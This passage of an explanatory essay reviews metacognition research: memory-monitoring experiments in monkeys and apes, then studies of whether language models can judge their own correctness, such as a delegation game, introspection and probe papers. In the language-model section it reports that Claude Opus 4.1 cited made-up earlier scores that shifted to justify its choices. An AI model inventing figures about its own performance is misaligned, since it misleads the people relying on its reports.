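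Here is a subject that monitors its memory perfectly. It takes a test with four pictures, where a right answer earns two pellets and declining earns one:

| State of its memory | Share of trials | Accuracy if tested |
|---|---|---|
| Can call the picture to mind | 40% | 100% |
| Would recognise the picture on sight | 30% | 100% |
| Has forgotten it | 30% | 25% |

Its accuracy on forced tests is 77.5%. With these rewards, it should decline when its chance of being right is below one half. If the opt-out is offered alongside the test, then on 30% of trials it can see that it recognises none of the pictures. It declines those tests and gets all the others right, so its accuracy is 22.5 points higher on the tests it chooses to take than on forced tests.

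If the offer comes before the test, the animal can only tell the 40% of trials where it has the picture in mind from the 60% where it doesn't. On that 60% it would still be right 62.5% of the time, because it would recognize half of those pictures on sight. Taking the test is still the better choice, so the animal should never decline, and it will show no advantage even though its self-monitoring is as good as it could be. So a failure on a prospective test, like the one in the pigeon experiments, doesn't prove that an animal can't monitor its memory, because it may have had nothing useful to monitor when the offer came.

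Sometimes an animal can work out its answer without seeing test items. *Working Memory in the Prefrontal Cortex* describes experiments by Tanaka and Funahashi in which a monkey had to remember a location and later look at it. The experimenters offered the escape after the delay and before the eye movement, and they included forced trials. A monkey in this task can have its whole answer ready before it decides whether to escape, so an early offer is less of a disadvantage. But the experimenters varied difficulty by changing the number of distractors that appeared during the delay, and a monkey could decline after many distractors without checking its memory.

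### The same monkeys with both kinds of offer

In 2019, Brown, Basile and colleagues directly compared the two placements of the opt-out in *Dissociation of memory signals for metamemory in rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*. Eight male rhesus monkeys saw a picture, waited, and then had to find it among four pictures. A right answer earned two pellets, declining earned one, and an error brought a short time-out. As in Hampton's study, the monkeys could decline on two thirds of trials.

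In some sessions the symbols for accepting and declining appeared before the four pictures. In others they appeared together with the pictures, which stayed locked until the monkey accepted. The two kinds of session alternated, and each monkey did ten of each. Each session had 120 trials, giving each monkey 800 trials with a choice and 400 forced trials for each kind of session.

The monkeys were more accurate on chosen tests than on forced ones, whether the opt-out was offered before the test or beside it. Brown and colleagues report effect sizes of 1.6 for the early offer and 2.3 for the offer beside the test. These are the average advantage in accuracy divided by how much that advantage varied between monkeys, so anything above 1 is large. The average advantage was bigger when the offer appeared beside the test, a difference that would arise by chance about four times in a thousand. Accuracy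 on forced tests was similar for both placements, so the tests were about equally hard.

This pattern also appeared when the monkeys could ask for help instead of declining. Eleven monkeys, including the original eight, remembered either a photograph or the location of a dot. On half the trials, they could choose to see the sample again before taking the test. The other half were forced trials, on which they had to go straight to the test. Brown and colleagues adjusted the delay for each monkey to keep accuracy on forced trials at around 62.5%, midway between guessing and a perfect score. All the monkeys liked seeing the sample again so much that the researchers made them touch the symbol for it between 6 and 52 times. As before, the monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose to take at once, and the advantage was larger when the test was in view.

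Brown and colleagues explain this with two kinds of memory. Working memory holds a small amount of information for a short time, like a phone number you repeat to yourself. Familiarity is the feeling that you have seen something before, and it arises only when you see the thing again. Before the test appears, the monkey can check only whether it still has the sample in working memory. Once it sees the four pictures, it can also check whether one of them feels more familiar than the rest. In their account, the two signals add together, so the monkey can better judge whether it will answer correctly.

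The monkeys took longer to accept or decline when the pictures were in view, as expected if they were comparing them. But another of Hampton's explanations fits just as well. Seeing the four pictures could make a monkey hesitate between them, which would slow its choice. If it had learned that hesitating leads to errors, it would also gain more from the opt-out when the test was visible. Brown and colleagues allow that cues other than memory may have contributed. They also suggest that the monkey may have already planned its answer and spend the extra time looking for it on the screen. The larger gain from the opt-out shows that seeing the test helped the monkeys, but not whether they were using familiarity.

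Familiarity was a fairly weak cue here anyway, because the same four pictures appeared on every trial. All of them were familiar, and the sample was at best slightly more so. Familiarity should be a much stronger cue with pictures that appear on only one trial.

The size of the difference also calls for caution. The chosen-forced advantage equals the share of trials declined multiplied by the gap in accuracy between the tests the monkey took and the ones it turned down. If that gap is 33 points, a monkey that declines 30% of trials has an advantage of 10 points, while one that declines 70% has an advantage of 23, although both are equally good at telling good trials from bad. Brown and colleagues adjusted the task to keep declining roughly between those limits, but differences within that range could still have changed the advantage considerably. Comparing the gaps would have been a cleaner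 test than comparing the advantages.

In the experiment on seeing the sample again, every monkey also did the task with the early offer before the one with the later offer for each type of material, so practice could have improved performance in the concurrent sessions. The first experiment avoided this problem by alternating the sessions, but all eight monkeys had already trained on a concurrent version of the other task and may have been more used to that arrangement.

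Even so, Hampton reports that Ferrigno, Kornell and Cantlon also found a larger benefit with the test in view. The early offer still worked both times, and that result matters most for self-monitoring. In *Retrospective and Prospective Metacognitive Judgments in Rhesus Macaques (Macaca mulatta)*, Morgan, Kornell and colleagues (2013) had two monkeys judge their performance on a single memory task both before and after taking it, so monkeys don't seem to be limited to making these judgments at one point in the trial.

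### Raising the prize

In the tube task, an animal may look for hidden food before choosing, and it is hard to separate looking from choosing in time. In the version for rhesus monkeys, a clear screen gave the animal two seconds to look before it could choose, but after that it could do either. Researchers therefore varied the food, since monkeys should look less when the food is better if the two responses compete.

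A self-monitoring animal should do the opposite. Let p be its chance of choosing the right tube without looking, R the value of the food and c the effort of bending down. If a look always reveals the food, looking is worthwhile when

**(1 − p)R > c.**

Suppose an ape that saw the food being hidden is 90% sure where it is, and the effort of looking is equivalent to losing 0.5 units of reward. If the food is worth 2 units, looking adds only 0.2 to the expected reward, so the ape should choose at once. If the food is worth 10, looking adds 1, so the ape should check first. People do much the same when they check their pockets for a passport they are almost certain they packed.

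This fits Call's study, in which apes looked more for better food, because the extra looks were unnecessary. Subias and colleagues also cite experiments by Marsh and MacDonald and by their own group, neither of which found the predicted drop. (Elsewhere in the review, they count Call's study as the only such test on great apes.) They still consider response competition a possible explanation for most tube studies, because so few have varied the reward.

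Varying the effort of looking gives another check. Suppose the food is worth 3 and there are three tubes. An ape that saw the food go in gains 0.3 from looking, and one that saw nothing gains 2. If the cost of looking rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the informed ape should stop looking and the ignorant one should continue. Subias and colleagues report roughly this pattern in apes, which made far fewer unnecessary looks when looking became harder but kept making the necessary ones. An ape that searched until it saw food would have no reason to treat the two cases differently.

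None of this requires the ape to think about its own knowledge. The value of p in the formula could come from how strongly the ape remembers the food's location. But the results make it unlikely that an ape looks merely because no tube attracts it.

### Seven explanations for looking again

Basile and colleagues (2015) moved the tube task onto a computer to test more explanations with the same animals. Their monkeys could take a memory test at once or see the answer again first. Brown and colleagues later adopted this arrangement. Seeing the answer again earned no food by itself, which avoids the argument about whether rewarding animals for declining a test creates the pattern the experiment is meant to detect.

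Six of their seven explanations did without memory monitoring. Two of these were behavioural cues and response competition, and the other four were:

- **Rote learning.** Rewards have taught the monkey to look again on some kinds of trial and to go ahead on others.
- **Violated expectations.** Something it expected to see didn't happen, and the surprise makes it search.
- **A general search habit.** It searches until it sees what it wants and then acts.
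- **Posture.** It keeps its body turned towards the right place, like Hunter's animals, and searches when it has lost that position.

The remaining explanation was that the monkey monitors its memory and looks again when the memory is weak.

Basile and colleagues found no support for the first six hypotheses. They repeatedly found that monkeys chose to see the answer when their memory was poor, whether it varied naturally or the experimenters had weakened it. They also found limited evidence that the monkeys responded to how easily a memory came to mind.

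The design of the computer task helps address several of these explanations. A monkey can't stumble on the answer while looking around, because it has to ask for it. When the sample is a photograph, the monkey can't remember the answer by leaning towards a place, because it must find that photograph among the test pictures. The experimenter can also offer the choice to opt out before the test appears, when there are no options to hesitate over.

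Finding no evidence for six explanations doesn't refute them. Each could have an effect too small to detect in a handful of monkeys, and a monkey's choices might have different explanations at different times. But combining several explanations would require a different cue for each condition, while a weak memory predicts the monkeys' choices in every condition.

That conclusion leaves room for associative learning. Brown and colleagues, who include Basile and Hampton, say their monkeys probably learned through ordinary association which response to make in which mental state. They agree with associative accounts as long as those accounts accept a mental state as the cue. On this view, rewards taught the monkey to decline or to look again, just as they might teach it to avoid a tone, but the cue was the state of its own memory.

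## New stimuli and new tasks

If a monkey declines tests based on the state of its own memory, it shouldn't matter much which test the experimenter gives. A monkey that has learned to decline when a box of pixels has a certain density must learn a new cue when the experimenter replaces the boxes with lines, whereas one that declines when it is unsure can keep using the same cue. Transfer tests rely on this difference, so to pass, the animal must use the opt-out correctly as soon as the test changes. Researchers run a similar check on language models trained to express uncertainty.

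### Why the first trials count most

"Straight away" matters because animals learn quickly. In the running score from the dolphin example, food for a right answer counts as 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. If opting out brings half as much food, it is worth 0.5. Suppose a monkey starts with a score of 0.7 for answering, carried over from easier work, and meets a very hard new stimulus that it gets right a quarter of the time. On average its score drops below 0.5 after six trials, and from then on it should opt out. A session may contain 36 trials at that level of difficulty, and if the experimenter averages over all of them, the monkey will seem to have transferred its opt-outs even though it learned them that day.

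An animal's first trial avoids this problem, but each animal has only one, and a single choice could be luck. *Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys* addressed this by testing 120 monkeys on one decision each. A person appeared to hide food in an apparatus with one or two tubes. Monkeys that saw this tended to search the right place. If something had blocked their view, they peered into a central spot from which they could check both hiding places. Rewards during the experiment can't have taught them this, but they may have arrived with a general habit of searching until they see food, one of the rival explanations that Basile's group examined.

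The new stimuli also have to be different enough from the old ones. A monkey that has learned to avoid middling densities of white pixels will probably avoid middling densities of grey ones too, because learning spreads between similar stimuli. That looks like transfer, but the monkey doesn't need a private signal to do it. A very different task reduces this problem, but the animal may not realise that the opt-out still works the same way, so failing the test is weak evidence that it can't monitor itself.

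### Betting after the answer

Kornell, Son and Terrace (2006, usually cited as 2007, when the study appeared in a journal) tested transfer with bets instead of an opt-out in *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys*. Their rhesus monkeys had already learned to bet on their answers in perceptual tasks. As Ferrigno et al. describe the game, the monkey first answers, for instance by touching the longest of several lines, and then bets. A large bet wins three tokens if the answer was right and loses three if it was wrong, while a small bet wins one token either way. The monkey gets its reward when it has saved enough tokens.

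In the payoff formula, R and L are both 3 and r is 1, so the threshold is (1 + 3)/(3 + 3), or two thirds. The monkey should bet high only when the probability that it was right is at least two thirds.

Kornell and colleagues report that the monkeys transferred this skill immediately to a new perceptual task and to a test of working memory. In the memory test, the monkey saw a series of pictures, then had to choose which of nine pictures had been in the series. A guess would be right one time in nine, so a large bet on a guess would lose about 2.3 tokens on average. The monkeys made large bets more often after right answers than after wrong ones, and they bet before they learned whether they were right.

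Bets have a practical advantage over opt-outs. The monkey answers every question, including the ones it doubts, so the experimenter can see how it did on those and doesn't need forced trials to work it out. Here are four ways of betting on the same 100 answers, of which 60 are right:

| How the monkey bets | Large bets on right answers | Large bets on wrong answers | Tokens earned |
|---|---|---|---|
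| Always small | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Always large | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Large when it feels sure | 50 | 10 | 160 |
| Large when it answered quickly | 48 | 12 | 148 |

Betting after the answer removes response competition, but the monkey can still base its bet on how long it took to answer. In the last row, 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones were quick. Speed is only a modest guide to accuracy, but the monkey earns nearly as many tokens by using it as by using the feeling of being sure.

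A monkey that had learned to bet low after answering slowly about lines could do the same with pictures on the first trial, so immediate transfer doesn't rule out response time as the cue.

Researchers can test whether animals base their bets on how slowly they answered by checking whether the bets follow response times from trial to trial. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance* reports such a check in monkeys that bet by waiting. After answering, the monkey waited for a possible reward, and the researchers took willingness to wait longer as a sign of greater confidence. Under normal conditions, waiting time was not associated with response time, so those monkeys were probably not relying on their own slowness, though the monkeys in the token game could have been.

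Morgan and colleagues found a similar transfer. Two monkeys that had already learned to bet after answering could also do so in a new memory task. Kornell and colleagues also showed that monkeys could learn to ask for hints on problems they would otherwise have had to solve by trial and error. Asking for hints is a useful way to control learning, but the monkeys had to learn to do it, so it is weaker evidence of a signal they could apply anywhere.

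### Raisins under four cups

Long training gives an animal more chances to pick up cues that happen to work. Templer and Hampton's six monkeys had relatively little training, and they declined tests less often when a new procedure strengthened their memory. *Memory Monitoring in Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta)* (Templer, 2009), the master's thesis that became the published paper, gives detailed figures for an earlier version of the study.

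The experimenter hid two raisins under one of four cups while the monkey watched, put up a screen for 6 to 48 seconds, then slid the cups within reach. On free trials there was also a small panel with one raisin under it, and the monkey could either turn over one cup or take that raisin. A guess was worth half a raisin on average, so a monkey that had forgotten should have taken the guaranteed one. Each monkey had 200 free trials before the main experiment.

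When forced and free trials came in random order, the monkeys got 80% of chosen tests and 61% of forced tests right. In the first session, they had already done better on chosen tests, with 82% right against 67% on forced tests. But Templer noticed that they did better when the food was under one of the two nearer cups, and declined more often when it was under one of the farther ones. When Templer compared chosen and forced tests separately for near and far cups, the advantage was no longer significant. The monkeys could have been declining because of where the food was, just as the clock-watching subject declined because of the delay.

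The transfer conditions are more informative. These are the shares of tests the monkeys declined:

| New condition | Declined | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody hid any food | 96% | 31% on ordinary trials |
| 96-second delay | 91% | under 1% at 3 seconds |
| The monkey saw the food twice | 33% | 56% when it saw the food once |

Two monkeys never took a test when there was no food to remember, so they never had the chance to learn that those tests brought little reward. The experimenter randomised cup position at every delay, so position can't explain the delay's effect. But the delay is a public cue, and the monkeys had already practised with lengthening delays.

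A better check is to compare accuracy on chosen and forced tests when the delay was always 96 seconds. The monkeys rarely chose to take these tests, and Templer found that only two of the six were significantly more accurate when they did. One of those two took only one of the 80 long-delay tests it was offered. The thesis's statistics imply that it got that one right, along with 4 of its 40 forced tests, which would happen by luck about one time in eight. The clearest evidence here that a monkey was using more than the delay comes from the other one, which chose to take nine tests and got all nine right, compared with 15 of 40 forced tests.

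To strengthen the monkeys' memory, the experimenter lifted the baited cup a second time before the delay began. This made all six monkeys decline less often, though one barely changed. Response competition could explain this, because the cups and the panel were within reach at the same time, and a second look at the food may just have made the monkeys more eager to grab the cup. If there had been no food, no cup would have attracted them, and they would have taken the raisin.

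### From circles to pictures

Brown (2015), in *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks*, tested twelve monkeys on five successive transfers. Six of them had already worked with Templer's cups. In the training task, four circles appeared in the corners of a touchscreen and the monkey had to pick the one of a certain size. The other three were all slightly larger or all slightly smaller. At the hardest of five difficulty levels, all four circles were identical, so the monkey could only guess. A right answer earned two pellets and declining earned one. One third of trials were forced.

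Eight of the twelve monkeys learned to decline the hardest tests at least 30 percentage points more often than the easiest, though some needed time-outs of up to four minutes before they used the decline response properly. The other four never learned to do this, and Brown dropped them from the study.

Before each transfer, the monkeys practised the new task without being able to decline. Brown then added the decline response and analysed only the first session:

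| Task, in order | Monkeys | Declined more when the test was harder | More accurate on chosen tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a circle (training) | 8 | yes | yes |
| Brightness of a square | 8 | not reliably | not reliably |
| Length of an arc | 7 | partly | not reliably |
| Rotation of a dot pattern | 7 | yes | yes |
| Memory for a picture, declining beside the test | 7 | yes | just short of significant |
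| Memory for a picture, declining before the test | 6 | partly | not reliably |

The monkeys did badly on the first transfer. They declined 69% of the brightness tests they could have declined, compared with 40% of the size tests, and two of them declined every brightness test they could. They had just shown that they could get at least 85% of the easiest brightness tests right, so taking those tests would have earned them about 1.7 pellets each on average. A monkey with a good sense of its own chances should have taken them instead of settling for one pellet. Perhaps the unfamiliar combination made the monkeys feel unsure of everything, including tests they were likely to get right.

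Brown suggests that the monkeys may have relied at first on a visual cue in the circles. Each new task would have made that cue less useful and a general sense of uncertainty more useful, so transfer would have improved. Alternatively, the decline symbol may have surprised them in its new setting until they had been through a few changes of task. All the monkeys did the tasks in the same order, so the rotation task may also have suited them better than the brightness task.

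The perceptual tasks also shared a public cue. In all of them, one of the four shapes stood out at the easiest level, and all four were identical at the hardest. A monkey that had learned to decline when nothing stood out could apply that rule to circles, arcs and dots. The memory tests removed this cue by showing the same four pictures every time and varying only the delay, from a fifth of a second to 48 seconds. The monkeys still declined more of the harder tests in their first session, when the opt-out was beside the test. This is the best evidence in the series that they weren't responding to the look of the display.

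The monkeys may have declined tests after long delays without checking their memory. Before they could decline, they had already done at least 20 sessions of the memory task with rewards for right answers, which was plenty of time to learn that tests after long delays earned fewer rewards. A monkey that compared this learned value with the guaranteed pellet would decline the long-delay tests as soon as the symbol appeared. Brown points out that delay was not a useful cue in the earlier tasks, so the monkeys can't have carried over a habit of declining after long waits. But they wouldn't need that habit, because an animal can compare the value of a test with the value of a pellet in any task, as the simulated rat of Jozefowiez and colleagues did. An animal that did this should also have managed the brightness task at the first attempt, so the early failure is a problem for this explanation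 too.

Couchman and colleagues had gone further towards closing this loophole by deferring feedback when they changed the task. Brown's last transfer test dealt with hesitation and response competition instead, by having the monkeys choose whether to opt out before they saw the test pictures. Their use of the opt-out still varied with the delay overall, but the difference between the shortest and longest delays narrowly missed significance, so the test did not show the same clear transfer. The monkeys had less practice with this arrangement, and they also had less information when they chose.

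### What perfect transfer would leave open

If a monkey passed every transfer test at the first attempt, it would have to be using something common to all the tasks, but that might not be knowledge about its own mind. Carruthers has made this objection for years.

A monkey might choose among four pictures, with two pellets for a right answer and one for declining the test. If it is 60% convinced that the sample was the tree, the test is worth 1.2 pellets on average, and the monkey should take the test. At 40%, the test is worth 0.8 pellets, and the monkey should decline. In both cases its belief is about the tree, not about itself. Beliefs can be weak in any task, so a monkey that takes the sure pellet whenever its belief is weak will transfer the habit perfectly to new tasks.

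The same goes for an appraisal of risk. An animal can judge that a branch might not hold its weight without thinking about its own mind, and perhaps it judges a hard test in the same way. The anxiety that Carruthers and Williams propose would transfer too, if a monkey felt it whenever it couldn't settle on an answer. Hampton notes that monkeys express frustration when they expect to be wrong, which fits the anxiety explanation at least as well as it fits self-knowledge.

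Perner's distinction also applies to transfer tests. They can show that forgetting affects a monkey's choices in many tasks, but the monkey may not know that it has forgotten anything.

### When confidence and accuracy come apart

High-contrast images made monkeys more confident but no more accurate. The University of Rochester's *Monkey sees. . . monkey knows?* describes this as an illusion that people share. The finding offers one reply to the claim that a bet only reflects how strong a memory is. If that were true, anything that raised the monkeys' bets should also have raised their accuracy.

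Carruthers can account for this result. Contrast is visible on the screen, and a monkey may have learned from earlier tasks that clear images are easier to get right. Its expectation of a better outcome from a clear image would still be a belief about the image. But the illusion does show that confidence is more than a direct readout of memory strength, which counts against the simplest version of his objection.

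Studies of monkeys with an impaired dorsolateral prefrontal cortex go further because, as Subias and colleagues report, the impairment left the monkeys' accuracy on the primary task intact. In the experiment with waiting times, the monkeys' bets began to follow their response times only after researchers disrupted part of this region. The bets were still somewhat related to whether the monkeys were right. The researchers conclude that the monkeys fell back on a visible cue because they had partly lost access to an internal one.

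This is a good answer to the suspicion that response time explains the results, because the monkeys evidently could use that cue but normally didn't. It is less decisive against Carruthers. To bet well, a monkey has to weigh a gamble as well as find an answer. If the disruption harmed only its ability to weigh gambles, its bets would get worse while its answers and self-knowledge stayed intact. Researchers could test this by disrupting the same region and giving the monkeys gambles with odds they had already learned, without a memory task. If the monkeys still bet well, trouble with risk would be a poor explanation of their earlier betting mistakes.

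Subias and colleagues mention that monkeys' judgements were more consistent within perception or within memory than between the two. This also makes a single all-purpose signal less likely, because a general anxiety or attitude to risk should work about equally well in both. The result complicates Brown's suggestion that one common sense of uncertainty lay behind the transfers. A monkey may carry over what it has learned about the decline button and still rely on a different signal in each kind of task.

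Others dispute the standard that Carruthers sets. Proust (2019) cites the animal experiments, including those of Hampton and of Kornell and colleagues, as demonstrations of metacognition without words. She uses them to argue against a view long common among developmental psychologists, that nobody can access a mental state without representing it as a mental state. That view seemed to fit the evidence because children acquire the ability to represent mental states at around five, and three-year-olds can't reliably report what they know.

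Transfer to new stimuli or tasks won't persuade anyone who doubts that the animals were metacognitive. A monkey that bets well on lines and then on pictures meets Hampton's four requirements, but it may still not have known that it was unsure.

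## Language models that may hand a question to a teammate

Unlike animals, language models can describe their own uncertainty, but these descriptions are hard to trust. A model learns to produce plausible text from human writing, including what people have written about being unsure. "I'm not certain, but I think it was 1931" may reflect the model's internal state or just the way people tend to answer such questions. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, therefore borrowed the opt-out from animal research and scored how the models used it.

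Replies from one of the models, Claude Opus 4.1, show why this seemed wise. When the prompt didn't restrict it to a one-letter reply, it added reasons for its choices. In different replies it put its earlier score at 22%, 36% and 64%, although nobody had given it a score. The figures seemed to change to fit the choice it was about to make.

### How the game works

The model first takes a baseline test in which it must answer every question. Half the material comes from GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and half from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Ackerman also made a short-answer version of the science questions and a multiple-choice version of the factual ones. On average, models got 30% to 75% of the multiple-choice questions right, and 9% to 42% of the short-answer ones.

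The model then plays the Delegate Game. The prompt opens with 50 earlier questions and shows the model's baseline answer to each and whether a fictitious teammate got it right, but not whether the model did. The model is then given a new question, which it can either answer or hand to the teammate. The aim is for the team to get as many right as possible.

In the payoff formula, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and delegating scores the teammate's chance of being right. The model should therefore delegate whenever its own chance is lower. Suppose it gets 80% right on the half of the questions it knows something about and 20% on the rest, while the teammate gets 50% right on everything. Either alone would score 50%. If the model keeps the questions it knows something about and delegates the others, the team scores 65%.

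### A baseline in place of forced trials

The baseline test serves the same purpose as the forced trials, but it also gives Ackerman an answer to every question, including those the model later delegated. An experimenter never sees how a monkey would have done on a test it declined. An earlier account of the project, *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?*, compared a model's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer with its accuracy on the full set in prior testing, which is close to the chosen-forced advantage. The baseline answers also let Ackerman check the model's choices question by question.

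But the baseline is measured in a separate session, while the animal researchers mixed forced and free trials at random. Hunger and tiredness don't matter here, and a model doesn't get better with practice between sessions unless the practice is in the prompt. The prompt does change, though, because each question in the game follows 50 others and instructions about a teammate.

When models chose to answer a question in the game, nearly 30% of their answers differed from the ones they had given at baseline, and weaker models did this more often. The game gave the models no reason to change their answers, so Ackerman attributes the changes to noise in the prompt.

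The baseline is therefore an imperfect record of what a model would have answered during the game. A model might delegate a question because the longer prompt has made it unsure, and the analysis would count this as a mistake if the model had answered correctly at baseline. Comparing accuracy across the two sessions is riskier, because a prompt that helped or hurt the model on every question would create a false advantage or hide a real one. The question-by-question analysis avoids that problem by using baseline correctness throughout, but it still favours models that answer consistently. When Ackerman removed the changed answers, the newer models' lead over the older ones shrank but didn't disappear.

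A closer copy of the animal experiments would keep the game prompt but withhold the option to delegate on a random third of the questions, so that forced and free questions appear in the same context.

### Removing what anyone could see

A model could delegate a question because it looks hard, without checking whether it knows the answer. For example, one of the factual questions asks which update to the video game Terraria added sawmills, and most people would guess that few know the answer. Surface cues are features of a question's wording, topic or format that hint at its difficulty. They are public cues, like the tones and delays in the animal experiments.

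Ackerman's remedy is a partial correlation, which measures how closely two things go together after allowing for a third. Let x be whether the model was right at baseline, y whether it chose to answer in the game, and z a surface cue. If r stands for the ordinary correlation between each pair, the partial correlation is

**(r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)].**

Suppose choosing to answer has a correlation of 0.30 with being right. If an easy-looking topic has a correlation of 0.5 with being right and 0.6 with choosing to answer, the numerator of the partial correlation is 0.30 − (0.5 × 0.6), or zero, and the topic accounts for the whole correlation. If the topic's correlation with choosing to answer is only 0.2, the partial correlation is about 0.24, and something else must be guiding the choice. Controlling for topic in this way is much like comparing free and forced trials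 at the same delay.

The controls included the question's subject, length and share of non-alphabetic characters. Ackerman added human difficulty ratings for the science questions and the type of answer for the factual ones. Some models report token probabilities, which are the probabilities they assign to each possible next piece of text. For these models, Ackerman also controlled for their own estimates of what percentage of college-educated people would know each answer.

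However, controlling for a cue removes only the part of its effect that the experimenter's measure captures. In the case where the cue explained everything, if that measure had a correlation of only 0.7 with the cue itself, the partial correlation would be about 0.18 even though the model still had no private signal. The topic and length of a question are rough measures of how obscure it is, so a small positive result could come from obscurity that the controls missed.

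### What the models did

Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the largest partial correlation between baseline correctness and the choice to answer was 0.3. Many models had correlations above zero, but few did on all four sets. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for about 9% of the variation left after the controls, so the models' choices depended only weakly on any information they had about their own chances of being correct. Newer models generally did better than older ones.

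Scores of this kind also depend on how willing a model is to delegate. If a model would get half the questions right but delegates only a tenth of all questions, its correlation can't exceed 0.33, even if it would have got every delegated question wrong. Some models rarely delegated even when the teammate had got all 50 earlier questions right. OpenAI's models were especially inclined to answer questions themselves, and Ackerman thinks this may explain GPT-5's poor results. Almost all the models delegated more to a better teammate, so most took the teammate's ability into account.

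Ackerman's second measure replaces correctness with the entropy of the model's answers at baseline. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the options:

**H = −Σ p log₂ p**

With four options, a model that puts 97% probability on one and 1% on each of the others has an entropy of 0.24 bits, while an even spread gives 2 bits. If models delegate when they are unsure which answer is right, they should delegate high-entropy questions. The partial correlation between entropy and delegation was nearly 0.5 for the best model, and most of the models that report token probabilities showed some effect.

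Entropy gives higher scores partly because the model's uncertainty doesn't have to match its errors. At baseline, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher token probability than a randomly chosen wrong one only 50% to 75% of the time, where 50% is chance. (Token probabilities are still usually a better guide than what models write about their confidence, according to *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025).) A model could delegate exactly the questions it was most uncertain about and still keep many it would get wrong, much like the monkey that was most uncertain near its own misplaced border between sparse and dense. The entropy result is therefore better evidence that something inside the model affects the choice, while the correctness result is better evidence that models delegate the questions they would get wrong.

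Surface cues often predicted delegation at least as well as correctness or entropy did. For nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation, models wrongly delegated more of the questions they were better at. For example, several models delegated more of the factual questions with numerical answers, although they had done better than average on those at baseline.

Unsurprisingly, the teams did poorly. A model that delegated well should have raised its team's score above that of the better partner. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this, by 5.4 percentage points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones. Most teams scored well below their better partner, so they would have done better if the model had given that partner every question.

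### Simpler versions and a stricter one

To check whether the teammate was worth including, Ackerman also asked models to rate their confidence of getting each question right on an eight-step scale. In most comparisons, these self-reports followed surface cues more closely than delegation did, and entropy less closely. This supports the decision to score behaviour, though the self-reports had some value.

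A "Pass Game" removed the teammate but still let the model opt out. A right answer earned a point, an error lost one and passing earned nothing, so passing was the better choice when the chance of being right was below one half. The results were broadly similar, but passing depended more than delegating did on how hard the model thought the question was for people in general. Delegating also seemed to follow entropy a little more closely, though that difference narrowly missed significance. The teammate appears to have helped somewhat, perhaps because watching someone else succeed and fail on similar questions makes a model rely less on its usual idea of a hard question.

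The most important variant concerns response competition, an explanation that Hampton ruled out for his monkeys by offering the opt-out early. In the multiple-choice game, the model replies with a single letter, which either answers the question or delegates it. The answer letters and the delegation letter are therefore competing responses, and the model gives whichever is strongest.

This could produce the entropy result if, for example, the delegating letter had a constant strength of 0.5 and the four answers shared a total strength of 1. The model would give an answer with a strength of 0.97, but it would delegate if the answers had strengths of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, because none of them reaches 0.5. Like the simulated rat with the constant opt-out, it would reliably delegate high-entropy questions without assessing its uncertainty.

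In the decision-only version, the model first chooses whether to answer or delegate. It sees the question again and answers only if it chose to answer. Answer letters are not valid replies at the first stage, so the model no longer has to choose between them and the letter for delegating. Models still tended to delegate questions on which their baseline entropy was high, but the effect was smaller.

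The drop might mean that competition between letters produced part of the original result. But Ackerman concedes that the two-step instructions are awkward and may have confused the models. The variant also included only models that had succeeded in the main game, and a group picked for high scores usually scores lower when tested again.

The remaining results are fairly good evidence against the simplest form of response competition. They don't rule out a subtler form, because the model has already seen the question when it chooses and may have partly worked out an answer internally. A strong answer could then strengthen the reply that leads to it, just as a familiar picture might make the symbol that leads to it more attractive.

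The tested models came out between February 2024 and August 2025, and there seems to be no published rerun of the game on models from 2026. Since scores rose with release date, newer models may well do better. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of the field, treat the result as a sign that self-assessment may depend on the task, because models have done badly at predicting their own success in other settings. (Ackerman's paper has another game, in which a model has to avoid repeating an answer it can't see, but that tests whether it can anticipate its own output.)

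### Could another model have made the same choice?

Hampton asked who else could have made the judgement. With language models, researchers can answer this by giving a second model the same information. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a model that introspects should judge itself better than an outside model can, an advantage researchers call privileged access.

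The best-known positive result is in *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a model to predict simple features of its own replies, such as whether a number it gave would be even or odd. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first model's replies. Llama 70B predicted its own replies 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted them, even though GPT-4o was the stronger model. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed with it.

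This is good evidence that a model can use information about itself that an observer lacks. However, the models needed training to do it, and they failed on harder tasks, such as predicting features of a story they would write. A model might also succeed by working out its reply internally and reporting the feature, without having to judge how likely the reply is to be right. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) later tested smaller models on different predictions and found that the outside model did just as well.

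The advantage mostly disappears when models predict whether an answer will be right. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because Llama answers about 78% of such questions correctly and always predicting "yes" would have been about as accurate.

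*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) gives a better reason for caution about negative results. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, and the results of the models in this study matched on about 80% of factual questions. An outside model's own result would therefore correctly predict another model's about 80% of the time. So the researchers looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict success from a model's internal activity. On factual questions, probes of the model's own activity did about 5% better than probes of another model's, but in mathematics they did no better.

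So at least the fairly small models that the study examined have some private information about their factual knowledge. But the researchers used classifiers to extract this information, and a model may contain it without using it to decide anything.

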